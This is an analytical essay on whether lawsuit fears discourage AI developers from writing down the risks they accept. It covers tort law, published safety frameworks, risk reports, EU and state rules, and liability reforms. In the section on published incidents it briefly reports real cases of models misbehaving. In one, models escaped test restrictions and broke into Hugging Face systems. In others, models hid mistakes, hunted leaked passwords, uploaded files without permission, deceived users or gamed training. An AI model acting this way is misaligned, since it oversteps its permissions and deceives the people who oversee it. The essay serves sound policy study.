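If either the chance or the penalty were half as large, the company would break even. Nobody knows either number for an AI developer. The experiments with mock jurors make an extra penalty plausible, but they can't show how large it would be, and the penalty disappeared when the defendant explained what its analysis was for. A lawyer who remembers the $4.8 billion verdict against GM may still imagine a penalty of $1 billion. At a 2 percent chance, the expected cost would be $20 million, so the company would give up an analysis worth $10 million to it, even if the lawyer's fear was exaggerated.

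V is also easy to misjudge. People can discuss a risk without writing anything down, so V is only the value that writing adds to talking. That may be very little when three engineers are at one table, but it is probably large when a decision draws on test results from several teams. If a release is worth $500 million to a developer, a written analysis that improves the decision by 0.4 percent of that amount covers the $2 million.

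The argument does not depend on anyone doing this calculation. The GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings were following a rule that no one seems to have issued. A researcher who writes that a model might kill people risks having those words presented at a trial under their name, while most of the benefit of a better decision goes to others. The researcher may therefore have a stronger reason than the company to avoid writing the risk down.

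### The price of not looking

A company that avoids studying a danger can also be held liable for the resulting harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American negligence law would apply to AI developers. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts treat a failure to follow an industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people could misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Van der Merwe et al. think it plausible that the company would be liable.

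This changes the model's result. If the same jury would add $60 million when the company had never assessed the risk, writing the analysis would increase the award by only $40 million. With a 2 percent chance of paying that increase, the expected cost of writing the analysis is $800,000. That is less than the $1 million the analysis is worth, so the company writes it.

However, the usual practices consist mostly of tests. A developer can run every standard test, file the scores, and never write down how much harm it expects or why it finds that acceptable. Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law would require little more. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that a developer that does the usual testing is unlikely to be liable if a criminal gets around its safeguards to run a large scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards probably wouldn't hold.

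If he is right, a written record that it knew of a weakness would hurt an AI developer less than it hurt Ford, at least in a negligence case. Grimshaw, however, rested on strict liability for a defective product, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common answer so far is that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

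Courts usually don't hold anyone liable for injuries that nobody could have foreseen, which might give a developer another reason not to write a risk down. But the broad dangers of AI can no longer pass as unforeseeable, because experts have warned about misuse for years and the companies have acknowledged it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A written estimate that a model's filter misses one dangerous request in fifty would still add something to the common knowledge that models may help hackers, and it could be the most important exhibit in a trial.

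Lawsuits may be less likely over AI than over cars. The owner of a burned Pinto knew which company had made it, but a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone whose. Most claims with merit settle before judgment, so juries see few of the documents, although a damaging memo can increase the settlement.

### Damage too large to pay for

A court can't take more from a company than the company has. Weil uses the example of an AI system that kills a million people. American transport regulators now value a statistical life at $14.2 million, which would put the harm at $14.2 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay.

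The limit on what a developer can lose has two opposite effects on its incentive to write down risks. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and a written analysis would halve that chance. The analysis would reduce the expected harm by $10 million, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $2.5 million, because the developer can lose at most $5 billion. Liability therefore gives it only a quarter of the incentive it should have to look for the risk. But an extra penalty for having written the analysis would not increase its loss, since compensation alone would already take everything it has, so fear of a jury gives it no reason to avoid writing about this risk.

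That reasoning assumes that the analysis comes out only after the disaster, but it could come out earlier, in a lawsuit over a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages in such near misses, based on the catastrophe that might have happened instead. Courts would need an estimate of how likely that catastrophe was, and the developer's own would be the obvious place to start. Unless the law also gave developers some reason to make these estimates, his proposal could discourage them from doing so, since a written estimate could greatly increase the damages they owe.

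So the fear of being punished for a calculation should be strongest for harms large enough to bring a serious lawsuit but small enough for the company to survive it, such as the death of a user or a cyberattack on a chain of hospitals.

### What lawyers have asked for

The lawsuits now before American courts are mostly of that middle size. News Anyway's *Why the AI Industry's Safety Record Is Now a Federal Court Exhibit* (2026) lists defendants including OpenAI, Meta, and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. Plaintiffs blame AI products for encouraging self-harm and for a fatal shooting. They argue that the companies had internal information about the risks, could have built safeguards, and decided not to.

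The records at issue include internal analyses of how models behave and reports from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. News Anyway reports that in some cases these records differ noticeably from what the companies told the public. The article doesn't identify the documents, so this claim is weak evidence about any particular company. It is more believable as a description of what the plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for, because lawyers have long looked for such differences when suing carmakers and drug companies.

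Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, has also exposed internal material about how the company handled safety, even though the case may be decided on narrower questions of contract. An AI developer can't predict which dispute will make its files public, and a note about a model's dangers may come out because a former partner, a competitor or an investor sued over something else.

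Officials can also demand records, often before anyone has been injured. Zvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions that Florida's attorney general added to the pressure on AI developers in late September 2026. A company that worries only about juries would therefore underestimate how likely outsiders are to see its records.

If lawyers are looking for a gap between what a company said and what it knew, the company can close it by writing less in private, as the argument about documentation chill predicts, or by saying more in public. Lawyers gain little from obtaining an assessment in discovery if the company has already published it. Some developers now make considerably more of their assessments public.

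### Twelve published policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and when it will go ahead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first company adopted such a policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one.

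Most of the frameworks set thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model comes close, the developer has to protect it better against theft and misuse. Nine of the twelve also describe conditions for halting a release, and eight describe conditions for halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion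 would have scored 51.

Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining a *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept, such as a certain chance per year of a given number of deaths. Several used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way of measuring them, and none published a probability or severity score for the dangers it had identified. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one, and that outsiders can't examine an unstated tolerance or notice when it changes.

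The frameworks were vaguest about steps that could be costly for the company. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and they often left unclear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Low scores don't prove that the companies kept poor records, because the study covered only published frameworks, not private files. The scores also don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks, so a developer could score well even if it broke every promise. The criteria describe an ideal that no company had met. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

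### Who accepts the risk, and in what words

The three best-known developers have since added a good deal to the public record, but none has quantified the risk it is willing to accept.

| Developer | Who accepts the remaining risk | How it describes the risk | Main public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior executives, the board and an outside trust can veto major advances | Ratings such as "very low" and "low" | Risk reports every three to six months |
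| OpenAI | A safety advisory group may review decisions, and a board committee may oversee them | Tiers of capability | A governance framework, and a system card for each major model |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of several councils | Capability levels | A safety framework |

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a written record of accepted risk. They cover the dangers from the company's models as a whole and how well its safeguards work, whereas the system card a developer publishes with a new model mainly describes how that model did in tests. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses a series of claims with evidence to explain the company's reasons for thinking that its models would not sabotage its work. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, including how well it could keep secrets and reason without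 revealing its thinking.

The second regular report came out in August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic also judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than before, after discovering that a filter meant to block dangerous requests had contained a gap for eleven months.

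A company that mainly feared its own records would hardly have published that. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. He added the condition that it must not be leaving out the worst ones.

The ratings are much less informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "very low" means a one in a million chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and "low" means one in 10,000. The expected number of deaths rises from one to 100. At $14.2 million a death, a $100 million safeguard that removed the danger would cost more than it was worth in the first case and far less in the second. A reader who sees only the two phrases can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate rose a hundredfold or by half. A juror also can't use "low" as a starting figure for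 damages, which might be one reason to use the word.

In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), an earlier trial of the format, Anthropic redacted some passages where it thought the harm from publication would outweigh the public benefit. It showed the full text to METR, an outside organisation, and to an internal team assigned to find faults in the report, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A company that lets outside experts read and criticise its reasoning creates a record it can't later deny.

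These risk reports depend heavily on Anthropic's willingness to continue them. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 policy behind them as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic promised only to work towards making outside review of the reports a practice.

OpenAI has used the language of risk acceptance more directly than the others. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and Europe. The framework has a section called "Systemic risk acceptance determination" and covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. OpenAI will not release a model without more safeguards if the residual risk is above an acceptable level. Below that level, it may release the model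 and will "document a justification" for accepting the risk. The justification has to include foreseeable conditions in which it might no longer hold.

In theory, documentation chill should deter a company from writing exactly this kind of document. It might be worse for OpenAI than the 1973 analysis was for Ford, because it would be about the company's own model and written before release by the people responsible for it. If one of the listed conditions occurred and OpenAI continued, a plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury the warning.

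OpenAI's framework contains no figure for an acceptable level of risk. Its tiers describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI also writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from losing control of a model. The framework does not include those estimates, but any lawyer who reads it now knows to ask for them.

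Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR quotes the first of these levels for weapons, which a model reaches if its help to people with low or medium resources would cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by its size, so applying this definition would seem to require a calculation. The quoted definition gives no numerical threshold for the result.

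It is harder to say who at Google accepts the remaining risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison, quotes the company as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, with three councils listed as examples and joined by "and/or". Someone trying to find out afterwards who had approved a particular risk would first have to find out which council had met. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 11 percent for governance, compared with 49 percent for Anthropic.

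### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. For an AI model, the argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to try.

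On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Models sometimes learn to cheat or to escape their restrictions during this training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it did not think it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had already introduced. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

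The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of what its AI agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. A company planning to lose inconvenient evidence would not choose such storage. But the transcripts record what the models did, not why somebody at OpenAI considered a danger small enough to continue, and the September guidelines did not cover the release of models.

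A safety case also differs from the kind of calculation that mock jurors punished. It argues that a system is safe enough, so a defendant would often be glad to show it to a jury. A developer that fears lawsuits could therefore write excellent safety cases without recording what it would have cost to remove the remaining risk, or why it chose not to remove it.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company had revealed other incidents, in which models hid mistakes, searched for leaked passwords to other services, or uploaded files to the public internet. The oldest dated from October 2025. OpenAI promised to report future incidents within six business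 days if they are simple, within twelve if they need a minor investigation, and later if they are complicated. Staff who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if someone overrules them.

OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily, and it must have known that plaintiffs' lawyers would read them. They count against any claim that legal fear has silenced the company. They are weaker evidence about accepted risks because, like GM's recall slides, they describe faults that the company wants to correct. In September, OpenAI also explained publicly why it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which was too ready to deceive users and exceed its instructions. That explanation is also weaker evidence about accepted risks, because a jury can't punish a company for a risk it declined to take. It is harder for a company to write about a known weakness in a model it released.

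### Fear of lawsuits, or something else

Developers have other reasons to be vague, and the most defensible is that they don't know how large the risks are. Ford could estimate its risk by crashing Pintos and counting burned cars, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised an early version of Anthropic's framework for setting numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification, and warned that red-teaming has basic limits as a way of finding dangers. If readers believed a precise but unjustified probability, it could mislead them more than a vague phrase would.

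The twelve scores fit this explanation fairly well. A company that copied every developer's best practice would have scored only 28 percent on risk analysis, but 75 percent on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow older industries' ways of organising decisions but are still working out how to analyse the risks of AI. Uncertainty does not explain all the vagueness, though. A company does not need better science to name the person who can stop a release, or to write a range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in a million", and say which end it finds more believable.

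Competition explains more of the wording about pauses. A developer that promises to stop at a definite point may have to stop while its rivals carry on, so it has a commercial reason to write "may consider" instead. Several companies also measure their risks against what competitors' models already make possible, which lets all of them lower their standards together. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework it published in August no longer contained them. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but a company whose product has just exceeded a limit has a motive to delete that limit even if it isn't worried about juries.

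Legal fear probably has some influence, but it takes two forms that are easy to confuse. A company may fear punishment for having calculated a risk, as in the Pinto story, or it may fear being held to a promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a developer to liability, but reply that the frameworks are meant to hold developers to their commitments. The second fear is more natural for a public policy. A promise such as "We will pause if the model can do this" is dangerous to a company that doesn't want to pause, even if the company has never put a value on a life. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework, so lawyers have at least had the opportunity to soften its wording.

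If fear of American juries were the main reason companies leave out risk estimates, American developers should score lower on risk analysis than foreign ones. Instead, the nine developers with American owners averaged about 19 percent, and the three others, G42, Naver and Cohere, averaged 10 percent. This is a crude test, because three companies are far too few to settle anything, the American developers are mostly larger and under closer scrutiny, and foreign companies with American customers can also face American lawsuits.

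Lawyers were pursuing AI developers' internal records by the spring of 2026, yet Anthropic and OpenAI published more about their risks that year than ever before, so the dates also don't support a simple version of the argument. Without the lawsuits, the companies might have published even more, or less, since new laws, public alarm over the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits themselves all gave them reasons to show they were being careful.

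All of this evidence comes from documents written for outsiders, but the argument is about private ones, so comparing the two would be most informative. If METR or another reviewer with access to a developer's files found numerical estimates behind a published risk rating of "low", the company would have written its estimates down and kept them from the public. If the reviewer found that staff had discussed the numbers but nobody had recorded them, that would be much closer to documentation chill, and the reviewer could ask the staff why they hadn't written them down.

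## Rules that require or protect written risk decisions

If developers leave accepted risks unwritten for fear of lawsuits, legislators can penalise a company for having no record, keep the record away from juries, make the company pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger, or send in outsiders to check. Existing laws and proposals for AI often combine these methods, but each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

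### Britain: a calculation as a defence

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom the work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from older law, and Lord Justice Asquith explained it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Before any accident, a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a precaution, and could leave the precaution out only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

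The 1974 Act requires a British employer prosecuted after an accident to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A dated comparison of cost and risk, the kind of document that American companies fear, is an obvious way to prove this. An employer without one has to reconstruct its reasons in front of people who know that somebody died.

British practice also identifies who accepted a risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation*, project staff judge whether each risk is broadly acceptable, or tolerable and "ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Their judgment helps determine which level of management must accept the remaining risk. In the next step, described in the ministry's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, the contractor, the project's safety manager and a safety panel must agree that the risk is broadly acceptable, or tolerable and ALARP. A similar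 file for the Pinto would have named the people who accepted the risk of its fuel tank leaking.

"Grossly disproportionate" is a stricter test than Learned Hand's formula, which lets a company stop once a precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. In Ford's 1973 analysis, the rollover hardware cost about 2.8 times as much as the harm it would prevent. If a court drew the line at three times, Ford's own table would have supported the rule Ford was opposing. The $8.90 package for the Pinto's tank would have been worth fitting if it prevented about two-fifths of the deaths and burns in rear-end fires, even at the low values of 1973. (British law has no fixed multiple, and the 1974 Act does not govern the design of family cars, so this is only an illustration.)

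American legislators could not expect the same result from copying the rule, because British judges decide nearly all injury claims without a jury and rarely award punitive damages. They can do so when a defendant calculated that it would make more from wrongdoing than it would have to pay the victim, which is what the conventional account accuses Ford of. English sentencing guidelines also treat cutting costs at the expense of safety as a reason for a heavier fine. A British company is therefore protected by an honest comparison of risks and costs, but can still be punished severely if the comparison shows that it knowingly put profit ahead of safety.

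Deaths at work in Britain have fallen from 651 employees in 1974 to fewer than 150 workers a year recently. This is weak evidence that written comparisons in particular reduced deaths, because Britain also closed most of its mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period.

A bigger worry is that people will produce the paperwork without thinking about the danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster in 2009, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would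 have been the best chance to catch the design flaws that destroyed the aircraft.

### Europe's written reasons for going ahead

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for the most capable models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

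A developer that signs the code has to define in advance how it will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then has to explain in detail, in a "Model Report", why it found them acceptable, how it made the decision, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine the reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. OpenAI's promise to document a justification for accepting a risk closely follows the code's wording on these reports.

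The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only to the extent that publishing it helps assess or reduce the risks. The developer must keep the technical documentation, including test results and safeguards, for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market.

A developer that gives the AI Office no reasons is openly breaking its commitment, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer could also tell an American jury that it wrote the report because European regulators expected one. European confidentiality rules restrict what officials may do with the report, but they don't stop an American judge from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

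The required report also does not have to contain the kind of calculation that mock jurors punished. The developer must set measurable thresholds, but it can define them by what a model can do instead of how many people it might kill. It does not have to state what a further safeguard would have cost, either. The British rule gives a company a reason to write down how that cost compares with the risk, but a company can write a long and sincere explanation under the European code without making that comparison.

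Another gap is that developers must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management but can wait to compile that information until the AI Office asks for it. Even honest notes spread across several teams are less useful than a single explanation written on the day of the decision, because whoever compiles them later will know what happened next.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The Commission's enforcement powers are only two months old, so nobody can yet show that a Model Report has changed a decision to release a model.

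### What American states ask for

California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both apply to the largest AI developers and mainly require them to publish how they manage severe risks.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
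| Main record | Reasons for accepting a model's risks | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| Who sees it | AI Office in full, public in summary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

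California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests under state law. If a developer redacts a published document, it has to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

The California law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. A developer can therefore comply without assessing in writing the chance that its chatbot will encourage one teenager to kill himself. Developers probably have the most reason to fear juries over deaths of that kind.

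SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can check its public claims against careful private assessments, but one with something to hide may prefer to have no private assessment that contradicts those claims.

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits to this kind of transparency law. All these state laws could be short-lived if Congress overrides them. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

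### Keeping the record out of court

A duty to keep written records of risk decisions doesn't stop the other side in a lawsuit from obtaining them through discovery. Legislators or judges could instead make these records *privileged*, which means the other side can't obtain or use them.

In 1970, a federal court in Washington, D.C., created a privilege for "self-critical analysis" when it protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death. The court reasoned that doctors would not criticise their colleagues frankly if a jury could see the minutes. Other courts have accepted, narrowed or rejected the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from before an accident, reasoning that companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, including the wish to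 avoid lawsuits. An engineer can't rely on the privilege, because it depends on which judge hears the case. The reviews left unprotected in *Dowling* also resemble a developer's assessment before a release.

Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can analyse its errors, send the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, and in most cases keep it out of court. The patient's medical record stays open to discovery, so injured patients can still find out what happened. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. These findings are decent evidence that protection encourages people to write and share analyses, but they don't show that fewer patients were hurt.

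The hospital law also shows that a duty to document can conflict with a privilege. Courts in Kentucky and Florida have refused to protect reports that state law already required hospitals to make. If a legislature ordered AI developers to record accepted risks and wanted to keep those records out of court, it would have to protect them explicitly.

Aviation rules protect individuals who report their mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976, and its staff remove the names before anyone else sees a report. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports. Some surely reported mainly to protect their licences, but with so many reports it is hard to argue that professionals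 won't write down their own errors.

The system suits AI researchers in one respect, since they too may fear having their names attached to a warning. But anonymity would be harder to preserve, because a detailed report about a frontier model could come from only a few companies, while thousands of pilots fly the same model of aircraft. The aviation reports also describe mistakes that have already happened and seldom cover a manager's decision to accept a known danger.

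The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes. Lawyers suing for damages can use its investigators' factual reports, but not its reports on the cause of an accident. An AI law could similarly leave test results open to discovery but protect the company's judgment of what they meant.

W. Kip Viscusi, whose experiments suggested that juries punish such judgments, argued in 2015 that companies should value lives more highly in their risk analyses and receive legal protection for those analyses. His proposal would reward companies for analyzing risks properly, whereas a privilege would cover good and bad analyses equally.

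A broad privilege for risk analysis would make it harder for injured people to prove their cases. The best evidence of a company's motive is often that it decided to delay a repair to save money. The Grimshaw jury saw Ford's 1971 review, which recommended putting off stronger fuel systems until 1976. Under such a privilege, it might have seen only crash results and a price list. Legislators could reduce this harm by letting regulators read everything and removing the protection from any company that lied to them. Even then, an injured person would have to trust the regulator to act, and in 1974 NHTSA turned down the first petition to recall the Pinto.

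### Paying without fault

Strict liability makes a damaging document less useful to plaintiffs. If a company has to compensate people for any harm its model causes, their lawyers don't have to prove that it was careless or knew of the danger, and a record of what it knew can't increase the compensation. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for risks, since it will pay for the harm whether or not it looked.

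Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offers to state legislators. It would treat developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long treated blasting. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

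The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design and testing. If developers have stopped writing things down, the argument is stronger, because even a court order would not produce the evidence.

But the bill does not mention punitive damages, and it preserves every other claim and remedy under state law. A victim's lawyers could claim compensation without proving fault, then demand the company's internal assessments to support punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Grimshaw used Ford's papers this way, although California already applied strict liability to defective products.

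The bill also doesn't cover most of the cases where companies seem most likely to avoid writing down risks. A death linked to a chatbot would fall below its thresholds, as would a cyberattack that costs one hospital chain $200 million, unless the attack counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Existing law would still apply in those cases, so companies would have the same reasons to avoid written records.

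The bill makes written forecasts risky again for developers that publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. These developers would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm for five years after release. If a developer had written that criminals would probably use its model to attack power stations, the memo would help prove that the attack was foreseeable.

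In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls strict liability a partial solution at most, because evidence of guilt would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

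He also argues that strict liability could make companies more reluctant to gather evidence that their model caused a particular injury. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of who used it, but one that publishes the weights has no such logs, so victims will struggle to show which model a hacker used. Under negligence law, a developer that chose the riskier kind of release to avoid being caught might be found careless. Strict liability removes that counterweight. (Tsalidis' bill covers published weights, but a victim would still have to prove which model did the damage.)

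Strict liability also removes the legal benefit a company gets from showing that it was careful. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence law, a company's lawyer can urge its leaders to test thoroughly because good testing may protect them in court. His main objection to strict liability is that developers would have to pay for the harm their models cause but could not collect payment for all the benefits to other people. For example, a model that finds software weaknesses may help a few attackers and many more defenders. If the developer has to pay for every large attack, it may withhold the model even though releasing it would make people safer overall.

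Under Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer had documented its tests and "any decisions to release notwithstanding identified risks". The developer would have to keep contemporaneous records for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

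This comes closest to giving companies a reason to write risk decisions down, because an empty file would count against them. But a written record could also prove that the company knew of a risk and failed to warn people, which is another kind of defect under the bill. A nervous developer might therefore record its decision to release a model in the blandest terms the court would accept.

### Outside auditors and capped liability

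An independent auditor can notice that a company has no written reason for accepting a danger and ask for one before anyone is hurt. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation would make AI safer and reduce developers' legal exposure. They want developers to record models' dangerous abilities as they discover them, write a safety case for each major release, and let outside auditors examine models during development. They also want American risk-management standards to require written reasons for decisions that trade safety against other goals.

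They argue that voluntary standards already matter in court. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that tugboat owners had been careless not to carry working radios, although most tugs had none. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for ignoring a sensible published standard even if its rivals ignored it too. One such standard, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises developers to have a plan for halting a model whose risks are unacceptable.

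Kierans and colleagues also propose limiting the liability of developers that pass a federal safety certification. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what American nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident. A certified developer would know the most it could lose, so it would have less to fear from a candid record.

Their evidence that documentation protects companies comes from case studies. In research on nuclear power that they cite, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Aviation software has strict documentation rules and outside checks, and the industry has continued to innovate. These examples make the claim plausible, but none compares what similar companies with and without candid records paid in court. A record of careful testing may also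 help a company more than one that puts a price on human life.

The liability cap is the weakest part of the proposal, since developers already can't pay for the largest disasters and a cap would further reduce the share they pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) objected more broadly to such protections in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, their advice to the expert group whose report preceded SB 53. They wrote that excusing companies from liability because they publish information or accept outside checks would be historically unusual, and would give developers much less reason to take any precaution the rules did not mention. They compared AI to climate change, where decades of good information about the damage were not enough to make companies burn less fuel.

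A badly designed liability shield could make companies even more reluctant to document risks, as a bill in Illinois shows. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in February. As introduced, it would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Lawsuits would then depend largely on whether the developer was reckless, and the most valuable evidence would be a private note showing that the company knew of the danger. Developers would therefore have a new reason to avoid writing candid notes.

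Auditors may be a weak check on AI companies. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of these companies founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups, and some may still own shares in their old employers. The groups also depend on the companies for access to the models, so an auditor that embarrasses a developer may not be given access again.

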